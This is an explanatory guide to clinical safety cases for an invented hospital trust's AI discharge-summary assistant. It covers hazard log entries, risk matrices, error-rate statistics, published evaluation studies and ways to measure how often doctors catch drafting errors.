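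Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that grew out of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains its premise that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken part. The team draws a diagram of who controls what and then asks how each control action could be unsafe. With the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the team checks whether an action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

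In the trust's diagram, the doctor controls the list by editing and signing it. If the assistant drafts the list at 9 am, the ward changes a dose at 2 pm and the doctor signs the draft at 4 pm, the signed list shows the old dose. The draft was correct when the assistant wrote it, so someone studying only the list would probably miss the hazard. The safety team controls the assistant by reading samples of its summaries, and might stop after three months without a problem. The base-model supplier controls the model, and might replace it while the trust still relies on tests of the old one. The team turns each unsafe action into a constraint. For example, the software must refuse a signature on any draft older than the latest entry on the drug chart.

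*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a language-model tool for safety analysis. The hazards include a call to the model that nobody logs, outputs that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, a report sent out with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered description that steers the result. All of these come from the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them. The seller of the trust's assistant built that kind of software, which is a good reason to ask the seller for a similar analysis.

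STPA takes a lot of work, so the trust could reasonably run it once for the platform, hold a what-if workshop for every use, and apply guide words to the riskiest content (medicines, allergies and follow-up actions). A language model can help with the repetitive part. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found such models effective at working through the checklist systematically, and left practitioners to review the results. The trust should not rely on the assistant being assessed to find its own hazards, though, because a model that has never learned of a drug interaction will not suggest it as a hazard.

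All three methods start from a step that someone has described, so the trust could not apply them to the drug-dose questions until it knew the model was being used for them. The word "less", for example, leads the team to consider a question that leaves out the patient's kidney function.

### Ranking the controls

White observes that it is generally difficult to reduce the severity of a health IT hazard, so controls mostly have to make it less likely. They differ in how far they depend on somebody noticing a problem. From strongest to weakest, the main types are:

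1. **Removing the function.** The assistant no longer does the task, so it cannot do it wrongly.
2. **Technical limits.** The software blocks a dangerous output or action whether or not the user is paying attention.
3. **Display of sources.** The user sees the evidence beside the output and can check it quickly, but still has to look.
4. **Training.** The user knows what errors to look for and has to remember to do so on a busy day.
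5. **Warnings.** The user sees the same message every time, whether or not the output contains an error.

The order is a guide and can mislead in some cases. Removing a function can create a hazard if staff then use a worse tool, so the team has to analyse the removal too. Displaying sources helps much more with fabrication than with omission, because a link can only show where a sentence in the draft came from. To expose omissions, the software has to show the parts of the source that the draft did not use.

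Cooper argues that training should get higher priority. In his view, the safety control for a technology already in daily use is a clinician reading carefully, and almost nobody has been trained to do it. He discloses that he works for a company that sells scribes. He is right that suppliers cannot teach a hospital's doctors what to look for in its own notes. But if training is the main control for a fatal hazard in a log, a reviewer should ask why the supplier or the trust could not build something stronger.

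### Three entries from the invented trust

The trust, the entries below and their ratings are invented. The ratings follow the matrix in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a national standard for exchanging health records. The matrix combines consequence and likelihood into a number from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). A "major" consequence includes the death of one patient, and a "considerable" one includes a severe injury to one patient who is expected to recover.

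**H-01: Omitted anticoagulant change**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafting discharge summaries |
| Hazard | A patient goes on taking a blood thinner that the ward stopped, because the summary does not mention the change and the GP renews the prescription |
| Causes | The assistant omits the change; staff recorded it only in the nursing notes; the assistant wrote the draft before the change; the doctor signs without checking the drug chart |
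| Clinical effect | Serious or fatal bleeding |
| Existing controls | A doctor checks each draft against the notes and signs it |
| Initial rating | Major, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Further controls, strongest first | **Remove:** the prescribing system fills in the medicines section and the assistant cannot write it. **Limit:** the doctor cannot sign until they have marked each blood thinner on the chart as continued, changed or stopped. **Sources:** the screen shows the drug chart beside the draft and highlights changes missing from the draft. **Training:** doctors practise on drafts with deliberate omissions. **Warning:** a reminder to check medicines appears above the draft |
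| Adopted | All except removal, which needs a new link to the prescribing system |
| Residual rating | Major, low likelihood: 3 |
| Owner | Lead pharmacist for discharge |
| Status | Open since 7 September 2026 |

The rating stays at 3 even though the new controls make the hazard less likely, because the matrix gives the same number to a major consequence at medium and at low likelihood. Under the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a risk of 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. If the link brought the likelihood down to very low, the rating would fall to 2, so the trust has to explain why it has not yet built it. The link is close to the control the PRSB chose in 2017 for unclear medication changes. A trust that replaced structured medicines data with a model's summary of the notes would give up a control it already had.

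**H-02: Fabricated allergy**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafting discharge summaries |
| Hazard | A patient with a serious infection does not receive penicillin, because the GP's record wrongly lists an allergy to it |
| Causes | The assistant turns "mother allergic to penicillin" into the patient's own allergy, or invents one; the signing doctor misses it; practice staff copy it into the record |
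| Clinical effect | Slower recovery or severe illness from an infection that penicillin would have treated |
| Existing controls | A doctor checks and signs the draft; the practice reviews summaries before filing them |
| Initial rating | Considerable, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Further controls, strongest first | **Remove:** the hospital record fills in the allergy section and the assistant cannot edit it. **Limit:** the software rejects a draft if its text mentions an allergy that the record does not contain. **Sources:** each allergy shows the date and author of the original entry. **Training:** doctors learn that drafts can confuse family history with the patient's own. **Warning:** a reminder to check allergies appears above the draft |
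| Adopted | Removal, limit and sources |
| Residual rating | Considerable, low likelihood: 2 |
| Owner | Lead for the electronic patient record |
| Status | Controls in place; review due 7 December 2026 |

A false allergy introduced by a summary can stay on the patient's record because few clinicians will give the drug to test whether the allergy is real. Leaving out a true allergy needs its own entry in the log, since the harm is immediate and checking for extra allergies does not prevent it. The PRSB's log covers two ways a true allergy can be missed. A blank allergy field is ambiguous, so clinicians must record either that the patient has no known allergies or that no information is available. If staff record an allergy with a diagnosis code, the GP's prescribing software cannot use it to raise an alert.

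**H-03: Wrong answer to a drug-dose question**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Asking about drug doses (not in the original scope; under assessment, and staff must stop meanwhile) |
| Hazard | A patient receives a wrong dose because a doctor prescribed the dose that the assistant gave |
| Causes | Fabrication; out-of-date knowledge; the doctor left out the patient's weight or kidney function; the assistant accepted a mistaken premise; staff do not know that the trust has suspended this use |
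| Clinical effect | Overdose or undertreatment, including permanent kidney damage or death |
| Existing controls | Dose alerts in the prescribing system; pharmacist review on weekdays |
| Initial rating | Major, high likelihood until tests show otherwise: 4 |
| Further controls, strongest first | **Remove:** drafting moves to a separate screen with no chat box, and the general chat no longer answers dose questions. **Limit:** the assistant can answer only by quoting the hospital's formulary (its approved medicines list). **Sources:** a formulary link appears beside any dose that was not in the source text. **Training:** staff learn why the trust suspended this use and where to find doses. **Warning:** a banner tells staff not to ask about doses |
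| Adopted | Sources, training and warning; the seller is estimating the cost of removal |
| Residual rating | Major, medium likelihood, provisional: 3 |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |
| Status | Open since 26 October 2026; no approval until pharmacists report |

The separate screen in H-03 would let the trust block dose questions in the chat window, because doctors would no longer draft summaries there. Some doctors would then look up doses on their phones, so the trust would have to make the formulary quick to open.

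Tests in dentistry give some support to the cautious initial rating. *GlobalDentBench* (2026) assesses 19,080 answers from 12 frontier models to questions based on dental cases. Severe-risk answers were most clearly concentrated in the category that includes pharmacology, although that category did not have the most unsafe answers overall. Models also ranked differently on severe risk than on lesser risk, so a trust that switches to the model with the fewest unsafe answers cannot assume that it has also reduced the severe-risk ones.

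### Entries by use or by model failure

The trust could instead write one entry for each type of model failure. The log would then have eight entries, however staff used the assistant, and they would match the way suppliers test their models. The team would also know which entries to update when the supplier released a new model. But for the reasons White's study suggests, nobody could give these entries a meaningful severity, and their controls would be too general to check, with "Clinician reviews output" listed for most of them.

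If entries are organised by use, each can have a severity, a specific control and an owner. But omission would be repeated as a cause in every entry about summarising, and the team would have to search the whole log for each new model.

The trust can avoid most of the repetition by keeping one list of numbered causes and citing the numbers in entries organised by use. If omission is C2, the pharmacist who owns H-01 writes C2 and adds only what is specific to blood thinners. When the manufacturer changes the model, the team filters the log for C2 and repeats the relevant tests. The list also suggests how the manufacturer and the trust should divide the work. The manufacturer does not know what the trust's staff will ask, but it can describe how its product fails, how often and under what conditions. It can then pass these causes to the trust, with any controls the trust must carry out.

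### Proposals to add explanations to the log

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, which adds evidence about how a model reaches its outputs to the documents that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. The framework has five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release.

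Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the first checkpoint, the team uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The team finds that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. They enter this in the hazard log, retrain the model with more data and confirm that the balance has improved. After release, they repeat the analysis to check whether the model's reasoning has changed.

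This could help find causes that a workshop would miss, since no clinician could guess the model's weights. The uneven weighting is still a cause in White's terms. The hazard is that a patient with sepsis goes untreated, and the log should record it in those words.

The sepsis example does not apply well to a chat assistant, which has no fixed list of inputs to weigh. For language models, Gigiu suggests other evidence, including displays of which words influenced an answer and summaries of the model's reasoning. A trust that gets a model through a seller usually cannot see the internal data needed to produce these displays. A model's written account of its reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer, and a convincing but wrong explanation could make a doctor less likely to check the answer. Gigiu accepts that explanations can be unstable or incomplete and treats them as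 supporting evidence only. He also says the framework is conceptual and that nobody has tested it in a live NHS setting.

The more modest parts of the proposal are worth adopting now. Gigiu wants organisations to keep versions of prompts and models, trace each statement in an output to its source, and track rates of fabrication and omission over time. None of this requires anyone to see inside the model. The trust's log would need two more columns, one for the model version the team last tested and one for the version of the prompt template. A simple filter could then find entries that need attention because the tested version no longer matches the one in service.

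### Keeping the log usable

Hazard logs grow even when the software has a fixed purpose. The log for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which defines what shared care records contain, reached 37 hazards after a consultation on social care information added six and a review of sex and gender data added another. For the trust's assistant, 30 clinical uses and eight model failures would give 240 combinations, even before accounting for differences between specialties. Reviewing each for 20 minutes a year would take a CSO 80 hours, and most of the rows would be nearly identical. A reader could then miss H-01 on the ninth page, between two entries about formatting.

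To keep the log short, the team should open a new entry only if a hazard differs from existing ones in its controls, owner or severity. A stopped blood thinner and a stopped blood pressure tablet might share controls, but the risk of clots justifies a separate entry for the blood thinner. Hazards common to every use should appear once, with the platform case. Suggestions from workshops can go on a separate list until someone has assessed them, and the team should review that list often enough that serious suggestions don't wait for months.

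When the trust forbids a use, it should archive the related hazards under their old numbers, but only after a sample of conversations confirms that staff have stopped, because the risk continues until they do. A clinical safety officer must approve each version of the *UK Core Hazard Log*. The trust should keep that rule for changes to ratings and controls, but let owners update evidence and dates themselves so that the log doesn't go out of date when the officer is busy.

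Concentric states in its safety case report that all foreseeable hazards are known, which is a reasonable claim for software that manages consent forms. The trust cannot make that claim about its assistant, even if it adds hundreds of speculative entries to the log. It can put at the top of the log the date it last sampled conversations and an estimate of how many conversations each week fall outside any recorded use.

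## Estimating risk and measuring what clinician review catches

The ratings in the trust's hazard log are so far based on what people in a workshop thought likely. An assistant that drafts 2,000 letters a week makes enough mistakes for the trust to count them, and the counts may differ from the workshop's ratings. Most of the log depends on a doctor checking and signing each draft, and the counts may also weaken the case for that control.

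### The risk matrix

NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* explains that each standard has a specification, which sets the requirements, and implementation guidance, which offers "possible approaches" to meeting them. An organisation can therefore choose how it scores risk. Several national safety cases use the same five-by-five matrix, including the one NHS Digital and the PRSB published in 2018 for a standard on children's health records, and the one for the NHS's Core Information Standard.

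| Likelihood of harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (certain or almost certain) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (very possible; expected in most cases) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (possible) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (could occur, but usually will not) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (negligible or nearly so) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

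The severity level depends on the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several:

| Harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
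| Minor injury with early recovery, or minor upset | Minor | Significant |

A score of 1 needs no further action. A team can tolerate a score of 2 if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a score of 3 only if further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the team must remove or control the hazard.

Trusts can set looser rules. The Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys mental health trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) lets a project go ahead with a "significant" risk if staff show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In exceptional cases, it accepts even a "high" or "very high" risk if the clinical benefits justify it. Two hospitals could therefore give the same assistant the same risk ratings and reach opposite decisions about using it.

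A hazard can lead to several outcomes, and the team has to choose which to rate. For the Core Information Standard, the NHS team used the combination of severity and likelihood with the highest score. When two combinations tied, it generally recorded the lower severity. This is reasonable for the first rating but can mislead when the team rates the hazard again after adding controls. In H-01, the trust's entry for an omitted change to a blood thinner, a fatal bleed (major) and a severe but recoverable one (considerable) both score 3 at medium likelihood. If the team recorded "considerable" and later lowered only the likelihood, to low, the log would show a 2 even though the fatal bleed would still score 3. The team therefore has to look for the worst combination again at the second rating.

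### Turning an error rate into a likelihood

Suppose that 0.5% of the trust's 2,000 weekly drafts, or 10 a week, contain an error that could harm a patient. All figures for the trust are invented. If the signing doctors catch 80% of these errors, 2 a week reach a GP, or 104 a year. If they catch 40%, 6 a week reach a GP, or 312 a year. The model is the same in both cases, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the doctors' catch rate.

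The number of faulty letters equals the number of drafts, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Raising the share they catch from 80% to 90% therefore halves the number of faulty letters, as would halving the model's error rate.

Estimating the risk from H-01 takes a few more steps, because most faulty letters do no harm. Suppose that two of the ten weekly errors are omitted changes to a blood thinner and that, without the trust's new controls, doctors catch 40% of them. About 62 such letters then reach GPs each year. The GP, the pharmacist or the patient notices the error in three cases out of four, and in the rest the patient keeps taking the drug. If one in 50 of those patients has a serious bleed as a result, the trust should expect 0.31 serious bleeds a year, or about one every three years. If the new controls raise the share that doctors catch to 80%,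 the expected number falls to 0.10 a year, or about one every ten years.

The matrix needs a word for this likelihood, and the right word depends on the period the team has in mind:

| Period | Chance of a serious bleed before new controls | Score | Chance after new controls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 3 in a million (very low) | 2 | 1 in a million (very low) | 2 |
| One year | 27% (medium) | 3 | 10% (low) | 3 |
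| Five years | 79% (high) | 4 | 41% (medium) | 3 |

The same hazard scores 2, 3 or 4 before the new controls. People in a workshop tend to picture one patient and one letter, which gives the lowest score. The definition of "low" encourages this because it describes harm that will not occur on the great majority of "occasions". An error that harmed patients in 1% of letters would fit that definition and still harm 20 patients a week.

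The trust's log estimates likelihood over one year. The trust should state this period in its risk management plan and define its likelihood terms with numbers. For example, "medium" could mean a 20% to 50% chance that at least one patient suffers the harm within the year. The log should also show the expected number of bleeds beside the score, because the score stays at 3 even though the new controls prevent two-thirds of them.

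### When one fault harms several patients

In the severity table, every kind of harm moves up one level when it affects more than one patient. The definitions do not specify whether "multiple" patients must be harmed in the same event or can be harmed at different times over the life of the system. The assistant drafts 104,000 letters a year, so under the second reading almost every serious hazard would be rated catastrophic, and the rating would no longer help anyone set priorities. In the example, the chance of at least two serious bleeds within five years is 46% before the new controls.

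The first reading is more useful, but the team then has to look for single faults that reach many patients. Ordinary errors usually affect one letter at a time, but an update to the model can introduce the same mistake into hundreds. Suppose that an update raises the share of drafts that omit a blood thinner change from 0.1% to 2%, or 40 drafts a week, and that doctors catch 40% of them. If nobody notices the pattern for four weeks, 96 faulty letters go out and 24 patients continue the drug. The chance that two or more of them have a serious bleed is about 8%.

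The trust should give this fault its own entry and rate its severity as catastrophic. The fault scores 4 if its likelihood is low and 3, the lowest score in the catastrophic column, if its likelihood is very low. Early detection reduces the risk much more than better average accuracy, which does little because the danger comes from the change. If the trust spots the fault within a week, the chance of two or more serious bleeds falls below 1%, which is a reason to check medicines in the first few hundred drafts after any update.

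### What a clean test can prove

Before approving the assistant, the trust might have pharmacists compare 300 test drafts with the notes. Finding no harmful errors would not rule them out, because a model that makes them in 0.5% of drafts would still pass this test about 22% of the time.

The rule of three shows how much a clean test proves. If a share *p* of drafts contains a harmful error, the chance that *n* drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean result reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

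(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With no errors in *n* drafts, the trust can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

Three hundred clean drafts therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, which would still allow 20 harmful drafts a week. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, or one draft a week, the trust needs about 6,000 clean drafts. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 1,000 hours. A CSO who reads 50 a week would need more than two years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

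The rule applies only when the test finds no errors. One error raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the trust would need roughly 9,500 drafts to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that the readers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 drafts excludes only error rates above 2%. The test drafts also have to resemble the ones the assistant will write later, and they won't if they all come from one surgical ward.

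A trust can learn much more about a particular hazard from the same effort by reviewing the drafts where it could occur. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 weekly patients had a change to a blood thinner, which the trust can identify from drug charts, and that both weekly omissions fall among them. The omission rate for these patients is then 2%. A random sample of 300 drafts would probably contain no such omission, while 300 drafts for these patients would contain about six. After 50 hours of reading, the pharmacist who owns H-01 would have a usable rate, but would learn nothing about hazards that nobody thought to look for.

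### Published error rates

Outside studies indicate roughly what error rate to expect and what changes it, but they cannot supply a likelihood for the trust's hazard log. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* tested models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer care or screening. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly. An automatic grader marked 78 of its answers wrong, and an oncologist who reviewed them found clinically significant errors in 48, or 2.9% of all its answers.

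This rate is probably lower than the rate in everyday use. The oncologist did not review answers that the grader had passed, and the researchers dropped questions that their annotator answered differently two months apart, which were probably the harder ones. A CSO also cannot get a reliable estimate for 2,000 letters by multiplying by 2.9%, because each Finnish question asked for one fact from a list of possible answers, while a discharge summary contains dozens of facts in free text.

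Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, studied a document closer to a discharge summary. At a Chinese hospital, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each used earlier notes to write the senior doctor's first ward-round record for 256 patients with acute poisoning. Three senior emergency doctors then compared these records with those in the patients' charts, without knowing who or what had written each.

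| Average per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models fabricated content about as often as the doctors, one of whom had recorded blood pressure medicines that the patient never received, but they left out relevant information more than twice as often. This matters for a trust that relies on a doctor's check, because omissions are harder to spot than invented sentences, which are visible in the text. DeepSeek scored highest for overall quality, ahead of the doctors, but also had the most errors, so a quality score cannot replace an error rate.

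The reviewers judged that errors in five of GPT-5.1's records (2%), eight of DeepSeek's (3.1%) and two of the doctors' (0.8%) could cause permanent harm or worse. Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.02, but an ordinary chi-squared test on these small counts gives about 0.16. The models may be more dangerous than doctors at this task, but chance could also explain the difference.

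How a hospital sets up a model can matter as much as which model it buys. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Radiologists had labelled in advance which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, and the study counted those as high-risk errors. The table gives averages across the models for five of the conditions.

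| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A clinician's note supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same note with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Passages from one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same website | 78.1% | 10.3% |

In the remaining condition, the researchers gave the model as many passages as its input could hold. This took 50% longer than asking the question alone and raised accuracy only to 74.0%.

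The second row is an upper limit that no hospital can reach, since the clinicians who wrote the notes knew the answers. Still, it suggests why the trust should rate drafting and dose questions separately. A model drafting from a complete drug chart is given the facts, while one answering a dose question from memory works under the conditions of the first row. Letting the assistant search the hospital's formulary might close only part of the gap between the two rows, so the pharmacists need to test that arrangement before the trust counts it as a control.

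The study's title overstates the gap between safety and accuracy. In all five conditions, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk, so conditions with clearly higher accuracy were also safer. The exception was the more elaborate of the two kinds of search, which was slightly more accurate than the other but slightly less safe. The more useful finding for a hospital is that the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model's family for 8%. But each family contains both small and large models, so this does not show that the choice of model hardly matters.

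### How often clinicians catch harmful output

Two studies from Kenya show what clinicians did with a language model's advice in ordinary work. Both took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, retrospectively assessed a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that the clinics used between July and September 2024. Clinical officers could press a button for feedback on their notes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), including 37 with a major safety concern. The clinical officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48. Follow-up found no harm to patients.

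The clinical officers stopped 42% of the harmful advice if partial adoption counts as a miss, and 78% if it counts as a catch. These rates are close to the 40% and 80% in the invented trust's two scenarios. If the trust's clinicians caught harmful drafts at the Kenyan rates, then with ten such drafts a week, about 303 harmful letters a year would get through on the strict reading, which counts partial adoption as a miss, and 113 on the lenient one. The strict reading fits the study better, because the study's reviewers found 67 cases in which the harmful advice was in the final notes.

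Even 42% may overstate how often clinical officers recognised harmful advice. They changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of consultations, so some of the 48 harmful suggestions may have gone no further because the officers did not act on any of its advice, not because they saw the danger. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but they provide no evidence that clinical officers rejected harmful advice more readily than other advice.

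A trust that tested its assistant only for fabrications and agreement with guidelines could record excellent results on both and still miss most of the advice that could hurt someone. In this study, the reviewers found made-up or inaccurate content in 50 responses, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful ones contained none. They also judged that 99% of all responses agreed with local clinical guidelines.

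The second study was a randomised trial of a later version, which gave feedback automatically as the clinical officer typed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool showed a red alert when it judged that something in the notes was seriously wrong. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts:

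| Panel's rating of the output | Number | What the clinical officer did | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, or mostly safe | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

The clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of this mostly sound advice, and the panel judged 716 of their 1,000 decisions unjustified. They ignored 232 outputs, of which at least 190 were not unsafe, since the panel judged only 42 outputs unsafe in total. These totals do not give a catch rate, because they do not show how the clinical officers responded to the 42 unsafe outputs. The totals also cover only red alerts, so the panel's figure of 4.2% unsafe is not an update of the earlier study's 7.8%.

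The studies suggest that a reviewer can fail in two ways, by accepting bad output and by rejecting good output. A trust needs to measure both, because if it measures only the first, it might rate highly a doctor who deletes every draft and starts again. That doctor catches every error but gets no benefit from the assistant.

The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, which affected 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Independent reviewers did not attribute any serious adverse event to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. By the rule of three, with no serious adverse event attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.064%. The same rate across the trust's 104,000 letters would mean about 66 seriously harmed patients a year.

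Neither study tested a doctor checking a draft. The Kenyan clinical officers formed their own view before reading the tool's comments, whereas a doctor at the trust reads the assistant's version first and has to spot its errors. The doctor may do worse because a fluent draft shapes what they look for, or better because they can check it against the drug chart. The trust cannot settle this from published work, so it has to measure how well its own doctors catch errors.

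### Borrowing rates from elsewhere

A hospital with one part-time clinical safety officer cannot read 6,000 drafts for every use. If ten similar trusts have already checked 20,000 letters from the same product, their combined error rate is a far better guide to rare errors than 300 local drafts. If hospitals refuse such evidence, each will have to rediscover the same faults on its own patients.

The argument holds as long as the product is the same. Changes that nobody at the hospital would notice can alter a model's error rate. In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 65.1% when the researchers compressed its internal numbers to 8 bits to save memory, but it was 92.1% with stronger 4-bit compression. Accuracy also depends on the task. The models in that study ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% accuracy in identifying whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery.

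A rate from another site can therefore support a likelihood in the log if it comes from the same model version and settings, the same prompt template, similar source notes and the same definition of a harmful error. The trust can then use a local test to look for a large discrepancy. If the outside rate is 0.5%, 600 local drafts should contain about three harmful errors. The chance of finding eight or more would be about 1%, so finding that many would indicate that the outside rate does not hold locally. Reading 600 drafts takes 100 hours, a tenth of the time needed to read the 6,000 required to measure the rate from scratch.

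Benchmark scores can rule a model out, since a product that often gives dangerous answers to exam questions is unlikely to be safer on a busy ward. But they cannot be used to fill in a row of the risk matrix, because they do not measure errors per letter and the answers are scored without anyone reviewing them first.

### Measuring the doctors' check

The most direct way for the trust to find out how many errors its own doctors catch is to plant errors in drafts and count how many the doctors correct. Suppliers and benchmarks can't provide this figure. A pharmacist has the assistant draft summaries from past patients' notes, then adds realistic mistakes, such as leaving out a change to a blood thinner or misplacing the decimal point in a dose. Doctors review these drafts along with unaltered ones, which show how often the doctors change something that was right.

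How many harmful errors get past review depends on the mix of errors as well as their number. In the records that Zhu and colleagues studied, omissions made up about 63% of the models' errors. Suppose that six of the ten harmful errors each week are omissions, and that the trust's doctors catch only 30% of omissions but 95% of other errors. They would miss about 4.4 errors a week, and the overall catch rate would be 56%. If the pharmacist planted only wrong doses, the trust would record a catch rate of 95%.

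The test also needs enough planted errors. If doctors catch 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. With ten harmful drafts a week, that means between about 40 and 220 faulty letters a year could get past review. If doctors catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

Doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift. Some trusts might plant errors in real work, but a missed error could then reach a GP unless the software holds back every altered letter. A safer way to check whether the test is realistic is to record how long each draft stays open before the doctor signs it, in the test and on the ward. If most doctors take three minutes in the test and 20 seconds on the ward, the catch rate from the test does not apply to the ward.

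Doctors' time also limits what the control can achieve. At three minutes a draft, checking 2,000 drafts a week takes 100 hours. If the business case for the assistant assumed that checking takes almost no time, it contradicts the hazard log, and the CSO should raise this before the trust counts the check as reducing risk.

### Comparing the model with clinicians

Doctors make mistakes in letters too, so a trust that rejects an assistant for its errors may be choosing a more dangerous option. The PRSB allowed a comparison with human transcription for discharge summaries, and the NHS's guidance on the Core Information Standard also allows this as an alternative to reducing risk scores to 2.

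In the first Kenyan study, 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes raised a safety concern, while 7.8% of the model's responses contained harmful advice. This does not show that the model was five times safer, because the clinicians were recording a whole consultation under time pressure, while the model was commenting on notes already written. The reviewers also counted omissions, such as a missing diagnosis, against the notes, which offered more opportunities for omissions. The study does support a comparison of effects on the final notes, where harmful advice appeared in 67 consultations and the model's advice reduced an existing risk in 118.

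Zhu and colleagues came closer to a fair test, because the models and the doctors produced the same document for the same patients and the reviewers did not know which had written it. However, neither the doctors' records nor the models' had gone through a second check. The trust will never send an unchecked draft, so it should compare letters that doctors write alone with letters that doctors sign after reading a model's draft.

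If 0.5% of the assistant's drafts contain a harmful error and doctors catch 40% of those errors, 0.3% of signed letters will contain one. If doctors writing alone make harmful errors in 1% of letters, using the assistant prevents 14 faulty letters a week. If their rate is 0.2%, it adds two. The trust can estimate the doctors' own rate from archived letters written before the launch.

Harmful errors are rare, so the trust would have to check about 7,800 letters of each kind to tell a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.6% reliably. It could instead compare all errors, which are far more common, and assume that a similar share is harmful in both kinds of letter. The poisoning study gives some support for this assumption, since the average harm per error was almost the same for the two models and the doctors. The trust should drop the assumption if its reviewers find that the assistant's errors involve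 medicines more often.

Even if the model and the doctors had the same error rate, the risk would not necessarily be equal, because a faulty update can put the same mistake into letters from every ward, which a tired doctor could not do. A lower error rate than the doctors' would not justify leaving an avoidable hazard in place, and the trust could still reduce H-01 by building the link to the prescribing system.

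## Building the argument and its evidence

The argument in a safety case has to explain why anyone should believe the scores in the hazard log, because a log can give every risk an acceptable score without justifying it. For the invented trust, the argument also has to show which evidence comes from the trust's own wards, which comes from other companies and studies, and which does not exist yet.

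### The parts of a safety argument

A safety argument begins with one top claim, which should be specific enough to disprove. For example, the trust could claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting discharge summaries on its wards, provided a doctor checks and signs each draft. "The assistant is safe" would be too vague. The team records the claim's context beside it: the model version, the prompt template, the wards and the risk criteria that define "acceptably safe".

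The team then splits the claim into smaller ones until a test result, a record or an inspection can support each of them directly. It also lists its assumptions, which it relies on without proof, such as that ward staff keep the drug chart up to date. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, argue that the meaning of evidence from complex settings is rarely obvious, so readers need the argument to judge how far the evidence supports the claims. They think device makers' safety work is less transparent because regulators do not expect makers that follow ISO 14971 to present an explicit argument.

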